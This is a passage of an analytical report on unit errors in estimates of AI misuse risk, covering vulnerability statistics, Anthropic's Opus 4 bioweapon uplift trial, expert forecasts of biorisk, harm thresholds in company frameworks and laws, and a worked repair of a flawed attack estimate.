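The percentage also depends on which exploited flaws the analyst includes. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, but many were published in earlier years. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year. Dividing by Cisco's total gives 1.8% for the first count and 0.9% for the second. VulnCheck's 1.4% for early 2026 also includes flaws from earlier years, so the share fell from 1.8%. Comparing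 the 1.4% with the 1% in CyberScoop's headline would wrongly suggest that it rose.

None of these figures measures the number of attacks or victims. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. More flaws also need not lead to more attempts. The SaferAI team judged that ransomware groups already have plenty of vulnerable companies to choose from and are limited by working time. The totals also depend on recording practices. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, notes that the Linux project began registering thousands of bug fixes after February 2024, which inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025.

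Counts of flaws found with AI have similar problems. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributes 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, 14 of which (1.3%) attackers had exploited. It also covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to secure their software. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published flaws, and VulnCheck had confirmed attacks using one of them. The 126 published flaws are a better denominator than the 23,000 findings, because a finding without a public record is unlikely to appear on a list of exploited flaws. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would exploit about two of the 126, so one is unremarkable.

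Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also different abilities, and Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, treats them separately. It concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic launched the model alongside a security programme worth more than $100 million, and that extra effort would probably have uncovered more flaws even with an older model.

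In a misuse estimate, greater skill at exploiting flaws could raise the success rate or reduce the time per attempt. Greater skill at finding flaws could raise or lower harm, because it could give attackers more ways in but also let defenders fix flaws first. The seven-month lead measures progress in capability, and converting it into attacks per year would take the same kind of expert judgement as converting benchmark scores.

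Epoch AI also mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and did not cause a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ordinary cybercrime, which could double without any single attack being catastrophic.

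## From study results to policy claims

Companies and governments usually base decisions on a few headline numbers rather than a full risk model. The unit of analysis can change between the study that produced a number and a claim based on it.

### The 2.53-fold result for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company intends them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

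Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card, which reports the model's test results, each group had 8 to 10 participants, who had up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

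| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

These percentages are scores for written plans, so the 2.53 figure does not mean that 2.53 times as many people could have obtained a weapon. All participants, with or without AI, made critical failures. If any one of those failures would have been enough to stop a real attempt, no group produced a workable plan, and the ratio of successes is undefined.

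The same scores could correspond to very different changes in the chance of success. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and the score is the share of steps a participant gets right. If nobody in either group gets one particular step right, no plan works. If the steps are independent, and each has a 25% chance of being right without AI and 63% with it, the chance of a fully correct plan rises from about one in a million to one in 100, a 10,000-fold increase.

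Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. The small group sizes support that caution. Anthropic does not explain the ± figures in the card, but a rough 95% interval for the ratio includes 2.8 whether they are standard deviations among nine people (1.8 to 3.6) or already 95% limits (1.4 to 4.4).

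No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because it would have required a score of 105%.

The trial was one of six kinds of test that Anthropic lists for judging whether a model needs ASL-3 safeguards against biological misuse. The results of these tests were mixed. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous model. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where a score below 0.5 rules out the capability and a score above 0.8 indicates it.

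Those virology scores count the best of five tries. For a separate test of unusual biological knowledge, Anthropic preferred the average score (0.45) to the best-of-30 score (0.81), because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. The same objection applies to the best-of-five scores unless an attacker can recognise the successful try.

A later essay, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, describes the trial as showing that Opus 4 "enhanced human performance by 2.53× on relevant tasks", enough to trigger ASL-3. That sentence omits that the performance measured was a score for a written plan. It also presents the result as sufficient to trigger ASL-3, though the result was one of several and fell on the acceptable side of its own threshold. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, was more cautious, reporting that the model had been better than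 earlier ones at advising novices in internal tests.

### The case for acting anyway

Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was safe to go without added safeguards, so it could apply them to Opus 4 without showing that the model was dangerous. The company later called the safeguards a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training.

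A simple expected-value calculation supports this approach. Suppose a model has a one in 20 chance of giving the uplift in Righetti's scenario, which Righetti estimates would cause 12,000 extra deaths a year, and safeguards would prevent half of those deaths. The safeguards would then save 300 lives a year in expectation, even though the model is probably not that dangerous. Excessive caution is also easier to correct than insufficient caution, because a company can relax unnecessary safeguards later but cannot undo an epidemic. Anthropic limited the downsides of its safeguards by aiming the deployment measures at a narrow set of weapons-related tasks.

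This argument justifies the decision, but it doesn't make 2.53 a better estimate of risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI quoted Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and questioned whether the company's evaluations supported it. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world. According to Transformer, Anthropic expressed the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

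Whether a developer says "we cannot rule it out" also depends on the test. A trial with ten people per group leaves more possibilities open than one with a hundred, so a developer that runs the smaller trial may have more reason for caution about an identical model. A developer that runs no trial has no worrying result to report. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The lack of worrying trial results from the other six was no evidence that their models were safer.

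### From 0.3% to 1.5% a year

Another widely quoted estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of experts and generalist forecasters. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary, reports that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to a chart in the institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, respondents were to imagine AI reaching that level in the first three months of 2026.

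"Five times the risk" is correct arithmetic for the two medians, but it leaves out the baseline risk. At a constant rate, a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year adds 12 epidemics per 1,000 years. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk of a similar outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. A fivefold rise would add 0.02 percentage points for someone at 0.005% and 4 points, or 200 times as much, for someone at 1%.

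The survey's "human-caused" risk includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. If attacks account for 0.1 of the original 0.3 percentage points and for the whole increase, the risk of an attack rises thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%. If accidents account for some of the increase, the factor is lower. The survey's headline figures don't separate attacks from accidents, so the fivefold increase should not be used in a misuse estimate as the effect of AI on attacks.

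The 1.5% forecast is also not an estimate of what one test result would cause. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, so being told to assume it in early 2026 would suggest to them that AI was advancing faster in general. Their answers could reflect everything else such AI might do by 2028. Consistent with this, when respondents assumed that AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus, the median expert's forecast was 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for a good test score, even though the ability to make a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference could also be noise.

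The institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already met the test condition by April 2025, but nobody had asked the experts for a new forecast. Later that year, the institute surveyed 77 other experts and forecasters about an outbreak in 2028. Their median was still 0.3%, even though the outcome now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The panels differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score, but the result is still a reason not to treat 1.5% as the current forecast of the risk.

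*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders lower the risk in its influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. Because the abstract reports the 0.4% after the rise to 1.5%, a reader could easily subtract one from the other and mistakenly credit the measures with a reduction of 1.1 points.

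### When novices gain nothing

Readers can also mistakenly extend a reassuring result beyond the people studied. Active Site's trial found no significant benefit of mid-2025 models for novices in the laboratory, but this does not show that AI adds little biological risk from anyone. Forecasters interpreted the result cautiously. Of the 65 who answered the Forecasting Research Institute again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

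A null result in a trial with novices does not rule out an increase in risk from people with more training. Suppose AI does nothing for science graduates or the general public but doubles the share of biology PhDs who can make a virus, from 20% to 40%. With Righetti's inputs, the annual chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.16% to 0.28%, because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI.

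Experts may also gain more from AI than novices do. Transformer reports that in exercises with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. But experts have less to learn. If 20% of PhDs can already make a virus, AI can raise that share at most fivefold, whereas the share among novices could in principle rise a hundredfold or more.

Companies' categories can leave the same gap. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold concerned people with basic technical training, and its preliminary ASL-4 threshold concerned state programmes and teams with similar resources. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" biological threshold concerns novices who make known threats, and the "Critical" threshold concerns models that can do the whole job themselves or experts who develop new threats. A lone expert who becomes faster at making a known pathogen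 fits none of these descriptions well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers.

### An annual average against a severe-harm line

Unlike most risk models, Righetti's compares a result with a company's own definition of unacceptable harm. Its main AI scenario has 12,000 extra deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value based on figures from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, these deaths amount to $105 billion a year. Righetti rounds this to $100 billion and concludes in the summary that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which the summary gives as $100 billion.

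OpenAI's definition, which Righetti quotes correctly later in the report, has a higher dollar figure. It requires either "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. On an ordinary reading, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, so $105 billion falls short. The $105 billion is also a value placed on lives, whereas OpenAI counts deaths separately from economic damage. The 12,000 deaths can be compared directly with "thousands" of deaths, without converting them to dollars.

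The 12,000 in that comparison is a yearly average, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a period, a probability or whether the deaths must come from one event. Another passage suggests that OpenAI means single events. For OpenAI to track a type of risk closely, the harm must be felt as soon as it occurs, or be inevitable because nobody can feasibly remedy it.

| Reading of the definition | Without AI | With AI |
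|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Average deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |

If "thousands" refers to one event, every epidemic in Righetti's model qualifies with or without AI, since each kills at least 10,000 people. If it refers to a yearly average, the 2,000 deaths without AI arguably qualify already. In the main scenario, AI changes only the annual probability, and the definition sets no threshold for that.

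The model's other problems also affect the dollar comparison. Using means and allowing for people who give up early raised the estimate of extra deaths to between 20,000 and 30,000 a year, worth $175 billion to $260 billion at Righetti's value per death. With the lower attempt rate from Righetti's appendix, the figure would be $6 billion to $9 billion.

### Thresholds per event, per model and per year

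Some newer rules do specify the event. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the state legislature in 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, without requiring them to come from one incident. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

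OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both of its frameworks. In the 2025 framework, it means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the 2026 framework, it includes as few as 51 deaths or just over $1 billion in damage, so the dollar thresholds differ at least a hundredfold. The company acknowledges that its definitions of catastrophic risk may differ between the two documents. A statement that a model "could cause severe harm" is therefore incomplete without the name of the framework.

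A per-incident threshold can also rank risks differently than a yearly average does. The ransomware figures below use the SaferAI baseline's average loss of about $0.8 million per attack, and the other figures are invented.

| Risk | Harm per incident | Average harm per year | Above $1 billion in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack per century | $2 billion | $20 million | yes |
| 125 ransomware attacks a year | $0.8 million | $100 million | no |
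| 5,000 ransomware attacks a year | $0.8 million | $4 billion | no |

Applying a threshold for single incidents also requires deciding what counts as one incident. If a criminal group uses the same software flaw to cause $1 million of damage at each of 2,000 companies, the total is $2 billion. That exceeds the threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but not if each attack is counted separately. It makes sense to regulate single disasters separately, because they can overwhelm emergency services in a way that the same losses spread over a year would not. But a finding that a model stays below a single-incident threshold is not evidence about its effect on ordinary crime.

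The thresholds that most directly govern releases use a different unit of analysis, the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By September, the company had decided that it did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

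That is a strong reason for safeguards, but it is not an estimate of the number of attacks. If outsiders can't use a model above the threshold, it adds nothing to misuse by outsiders, while a weaker model with a billion users might add a great deal. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 definitions may not last.

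Per-model thresholds also need a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI's High biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic measured success for Opus 4 against those available in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with another Claude model, Fable 5, and finds Opus 5 no more capable overall. This is a sensible way to judge what one more release adds, but the conclusion depends on the earlier assessment of Fable 5 being sound.

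The choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent uplift. If people scored 20% on a task with 2021 tools, 40% with last year's model and 44% with this year's, the new model's uplift would be a factor of 2.2 over the 2021 tools but only 1.1 over last year's model. Ten successive releases that each raised performance by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6, even though each would show little uplift over the one before.

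### Incident counts without a denominator

Governments and researchers also collect reports of harm after AI systems are released, and people often cite a rising count as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that such a count cannot be interpreted without the number of opportunities for harm. Reported incidents could double in a year because systems fail more often, more people report incidents, detection improves, or twice as many systems are in use.

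The right denominator is often unknown or disputed. Santoro considers self-driving cars the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but that is a share of companies, and nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

In medicine, Santoro proposes three possible denominators: model outputs, clinical decisions in which a model made a recommendation, and patient encounters in which a model was active. Suppose a hospital records 30 harmful outcomes in a year with 3 million outputs, 60,000 assisted decisions and 10,000 encounters. The rate is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 2,000 decisions or 3 in 1,000 encounters. All three are correct, and an AI vendor and a patients' group could each quote the one that suits it. None shows that AI caused the outcomes. Showing that would require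 a comparison with care that did not involve AI.

Unlike in medicine, a complete count of attacks and their damage would be useful even without a denominator, because misuse estimates measure harm per year. Counts of "AI-assisted attacks" are a poor substitute because they rise as criminals adopt the same tools as everyone else. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a year and the share in which they use AI grows from 10% to 40%. The number of AI-assisted attacks quadruples from 100 to 400, but if the total number of attacks and the damage stay the same, the uplift is zero. Conversely, if investigators rarely learn which tools an attacker used, AI could double the number of attacks while the count of AI-assisted attacks barely rises.

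## Ways to prevent and catch these errors

Most unit errors are easy to fix once someone notices them. Correcting several in a made-up estimate shows which ones distort the result most.

### One estimate repaired step by step

An analyst wants to know how many biological attacks extremist groups will carry out with AI. The analyst finds a list of 1,000 extremist groups, a historical success rate of 20% for biological plots, and a company trial that reports a 2.5-fold uplift, and multiplies them:

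1,000 × 20% × 2.5 = 500 attacks

The answer would be meaningless even if all three numbers were accurate. The 1,000 is the number of groups that exist, and hardly any of them will start a biological plot. The 20% is the share of plots that obtained an agent, whether or not an attack followed. The 2.5 is a ratio of scores for written plans. The answer also has no time period.

The repaired version uses plots as the unit instead. Each year, 0.1% of the groups start one. In 20% of those plots, the group obtains an agent, and 30% of the plots with an agent end in an attack. AI affects only the chance of obtaining an agent, which it raises by half, from 20% to 30%.

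| Change | Calculation | Attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (flawed estimate) | 1,000 × 20% × 2.5 | 500, over no stated period |
| Count plots started in a year instead of groups | 1,000 × 0.1% × 20% × 2.5 | 0.5 a year |
| Add the share of plots with an agent that end in an attack | 1,000 × 0.1% × 20% × 30% × 2.5 | 0.15 a year |
| Replace the ratio of plan scores with AI's effect on obtaining an agent | 1,000 × 0.1% × 20% × 30% × 1.5 | 0.09 a year |

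Without AI, the same calculation gives 0.06 attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. AI therefore adds 0.03 a year, or one extra attack every 33 years.

Correcting the base rate matters most because it lowers the answer 1,000-fold, while the other two corrections together lower it less than sixfold. An analyst who corrected everything except the base rate would still estimate 90 attacks. But the base rate cancels out of the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, and there the correction that matters is replacing 2.5 with 1.5.

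### What each practice catches and misses

The repair suggests seven habits, each of which misses something.

| Practice | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A unit beside every number | Multiplying groups by a rate for plots | A wrong value with the right unit |
| A sentence stating whose success, at what, over what time | Treating an acquired agent as an attack | Gaps in the records behind the rate |
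| Conditional rates | Counting one failure at two stages | Changes in who reaches a stage |
| One place for each AI effect | Counting one benefit several times | Effects the analyst never considered |
| Ranges, with means as well as medians | Reporting a median as an expected value | Ranges that are too narrow |
| A backcast | A base rate that is far too high or low | A wrong figure for what AI adds |
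| A second estimate by another route | A large error in one of the routes | An error in an input they share |

Writing down the units exposes the worst mistake in the flawed estimate. It multiplies groups by agents obtained per plot, which does not give a number of attacks because plots per group per year is missing. Converting figures to the same unit can also narrow a dispute. In the argument over laboratory escapes, converting one side's figure from people to laboratories removed a factor of ten from the disagreement.

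The sentence for the 20% might read: "Of the biological plots that extremist groups start, 20% obtain an agent before the group gives up or the police stop it." The National Academies' chapter *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management* shows why such sentences are needed. In briefings for its review of a US government bioterrorism assessment, the expert committee heard people use technical terms in ambiguous, conflicting and incorrect ways, and it recommended that the government define every technical term in an explicit lexicon. A later National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), defines risk by four questions: what can happen, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what time period, which the flawed estimate does not specify.

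Using conditional rates prevents a fivefold error in this example. If the analyst used the share of all plots that end in an attack (6%) instead of the share among plots that obtain an agent (30%), the baseline would fall from 0.06 to 0.012 attacks a year. But AI can also change which plots reach a stage, so the conditional rate may differ for the additional plots. If only 10% of the additional plots that obtain an agent end in an attack, AI adds 0.01 attacks a year instead of 0.03.

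Assigning each AI effect to a single factor prevents the analyst from applying the 1.5 multiplier to all three rates, which would raise the estimate of attacks with AI from 0.09 to 0.2 a year. AI can still appear in more than one factor if it has separate effects. If it also persuaded twice as many groups to start a plot, the true figure would be 0.18, and an estimate that left out this effect would be half that.

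Ranges matter most for the least certain number. Suppose the share of groups that start a plot has a median of 0.1% and a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is 0.27%, and the expected number of attacks with AI is 0.24 a year rather than 0.09. The mean is sensitive to the assumed distribution, though. Widening the range to 0.001% to 10% raises the mean to 5%, and more than half of that comes from impossible shares above 100%.

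A backcast would have caught the flawed estimate immediately. That estimate gives 200 attacks even without AI, and if that is a yearly figure, it implies 7,000 attacks between 1990 and 2024. The University of Maryland's database has 28 biological attacks and attempted attacks for that period. The repaired estimate gives only two, which is too low, and checking its steps separately helps to explain why. It implies 35 plots, compared with about 132 recorded events, which suggests that 0.1% is too low. It also has 6% of plots ending in an attack, compared with 21% of the recorded events, but this difference may be partly a matter of definition, because the 28 include failed attempts. Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism overestimates instead, giving 79 attempts in 30 years, compared with 13 recorded cases.

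A backcast over those years cannot test the factor of 1.5, because capable AI did not exist for most of them. To test it, an analyst could ask forecasters directly how many attacks they expect with and without AI. Agreement with the first estimate would be reassuring only if the forecasters had not seen it and had not taken their base rate from the same database.

### How forecasters did on Active Site's trial

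When analysts have no data, they ask experts. Active Site's laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check such answers, because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters (median) | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 points |
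| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The typical forecaster expected about twice as many people to finish without AI as actually did, and about five times as many to finish with AI. An estimate that used the 27% as a success rate would have been five times too high.

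The superforecasters came closest on both success rates and on the effect of AI in percentage points. The virologists came closest on the ratio of the two rates, even though they greatly overestimated both rates. These ratios were calculated from median answers, so the typical virologist may have had a different ratio in mind. None of the differences between the groups of forecasters reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the superforecasters' estimates remained the lowest and the virologists' the highest in more than 75% of resampled data sets.

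The trial tests the forecast success rates better than it tests the forecast ratios. With 4 of 77 people finishing, a 95% interval for the AI group runs from about 2% to 13%, which excludes both the typical forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. The interval for the internet group runs from about 3% to 14%, which includes the forecast of 12%. Every ratio in the table lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI, but they may have been right about how much AI helps.

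Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, on average. When the team planned the trial, it assumed that 40.4% would finish with AI, which was further off than the median forecast.

According to a post from the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), written by a member of the trial team, predictions registered in advance are a very useful reference point. They show that the result was a surprise, which readers might otherwise deny in hindsight. The post adds that the trial helped to establish how much novices can do without AI, previously a major point of disagreement among experts.

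The forecasters who best predicted the trial's results still disagreed about the risk of outbreaks. The 15 most accurate gave a median risk of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. The middle half of those 15 answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, about a 70-fold difference, because the risk also depends on things a laboratory trial does not measure, such as how many people try.

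The range of respondents' answers narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as growing consensus. But people also move towards a group's view simply because they have seen it, and the survey offers no way to separate that effect from learning.

### Structured questions and standards for trials

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting better estimates from experts. Murray and colleagues use one version, the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate a quantity alone, discuss their answers, and revise them privately before an analyst combines the results. The nuclear power industry has long used expert estimates where it lacks data.

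Discussion among experts can catch unit errors that averaging their answers hides. Suppose two experts both believe that an attempt has a 2% chance of success and that a group makes 20 attempts. One answers "2%", meaning the chance per attempt. The other answers "33%", meaning the chance that the group succeeds at least once. Averaging the two answers gives about 18%, which is wrong for both quantities by the experts' own estimates. If the experts explain their answers to each other, they will discover that they agree.

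If everyone misreads the question in the same way, discussion will not help, and the estimates will fall in a narrow range around the answer to a different question. The panel also has to suit the question. The National Academies' 2023 report advises asking experts only about factors on which they have relevant experience. Virologists, for example, may be good judges of a laboratory step but have no special knowledge of how often police stop a plot. The report also advises telling decision-makers how the panel was chosen and how well it covers the range of opinion.

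Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed standards for uplift trials that would make results easier to use in an estimate. They want researchers to register their plans before collecting data and to test people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They also recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold ratio as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Active Site's trial, a standard formula gives about 53 people per group for a fivefold effect and about 530 per group for a doubling. A trial could therefore meet the standard for a fivefold effect and easily miss a doubling, which would double the estimated harm in a product of factors.

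When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the result is precise enough to rule out an effect of a chosen size. The upper end of Active Site's interval is 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold increase in the share of novices who finish but not a doubling.

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for control groups, and fixed versions of the AI models. Active Site's trial did not keep the versions fixed. The AI group received new models on days 28 and 35 of 39, so "with AI" does not describe one constant treatment. One interviewee complained that people fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform a few years after a model's release, when they have had more practice. Today's performance is the right figure for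 estimating misuse next year, but a decision to release a model permanently should be based on the later performance.

Full reporting also lets readers see what counted as success. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version of CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. They disclosed that they had lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended but before they knew who had used AI. They could not have lowered it to favour either group, but a lower pass mark can raise both groups' success rates, so an analyst needs to know about the change when comparing those rates with another trial's.

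Such trials are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests holding in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run on each model. This schedule relies on companies being able to tighten their safeguards after a bad result, which they cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

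### Whether careful numbers can still mislead

Some critics think these estimates have a more basic problem than their units. The main dispute began with a bioterrorism assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Experts estimated the probability of each step, such as choosing a target or acquiring the pathogen, and computer models combined these probabilities with simulated consequences.

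DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes, needlessly complicated models, and far more detail than the data could support. The council also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour.

Five members of the review committee explained that last objection in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They said that terrorists choose the best attack available to them, so it is a mistake to treat their choices as random events. Before 11 September 2001, they argued, experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

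This example wrongly treats the risk from one scenario as the risk from all of them. If terrorists had 1,000 possible combinations of target and weapon, each with a 0.01% chance of being used in a given year, each combination would look negligible, but the chance of an attack would be about 10%. An analyst has to add up the scenarios before judging the threat. The committee members' complaint about false precision is more convincing. The disease models needed detailed inputs that could not be estimated from data for any pathogen on the list, so the results looked more exact than they were.

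In a review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) rejected the main criticisms. It acknowledged only one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results. It said intelligence analysts had taken terrorists' goals and decisions into account when they gave their probabilities. DHS also objected that the committee's alternative models assumed terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict.

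DHS added that a simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the assessment's priorities. This second estimate tested only the ranking, so it could not have revealed a mistake that made every risk ten times too high.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented records for two types of attack to show how a success rate can mislead even when every count is correct.

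| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works better than type A for both kinds of attacker, and looks worse overall only because ordinary attackers choose it more often. A defender who sees only the bottom row will therefore protect against type A. If that defence led everyone who used type A to switch to type B, the expected number of successes from their 1,100 attacks would be about 120 using the bottom row, but about 920 using the separate rates for each kind of attacker.

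The same error can occur with AI. If type A means attacks without AI and type B means attacks with it, attacks with AI would succeed a quarter as often overall, even though AI roughly doubled the success rate of each kind of attacker. Incident records that don't separate skilled attackers from novices could hide a large uplift in this way.

Brown and Cox's main argument is that attackers act on what they know, while the defender's experts can only use what the defender knows. In another of their examples, an attacker has two plans, with 30% and 60% chances of success, and may be able to find out in advance whether a plan would work.

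| What the attacker can find out | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the 60% plan would work | 100% | 72% |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 72% |

Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in the last case, because the attacker sometimes gives up. Attacks are fewest in that case, but successful attacks are least likely when the attacker can't find out anything, so their own example contains a unit error. In practice, an AI system that helped attackers test their plans could reduce the number of attempts and still increase the harm.

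One recommendation is to choose measures that work reasonably well whatever the attacker knows. In the example, a successful undefended attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each of the two. Protecting only against the plan with a 60% chance of success leaves between 60,000 and 342,000 expected deaths, depending on what the attacker can find out. Splitting the protection leaves between 120,000 and 144,000, so the defender does not have to guess correctly what the attacker knows.

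In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. These estimates rest on personal judgement because there are no similar past events or tested theory to draw on. Misuse estimates have a firmer basis because they can use records of past plots and crimes and the results of experimental trials. The objection still applies to some of their inputs, especially the number of people who would attempt an attack only because AI made it look possible.

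The main reply is that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of a tenfold increase is easy to check against later losses. The National Academies' 2023 report likewise says risk analysis is useful because it makes assumptions and evidence clear, and that it should inform decisions rather than dictate them.

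Suppose one analyst expects 0.09 attacks a year with AI and another expects 9. If both say only that they are concerned, nobody will notice the hundredfold gap. Publishing the factors in each estimate might show readers that the analysts disagree only about how many groups start a plot. Readers can then look for evidence on that question, much as Active Site's trial did for the abilities of novices.

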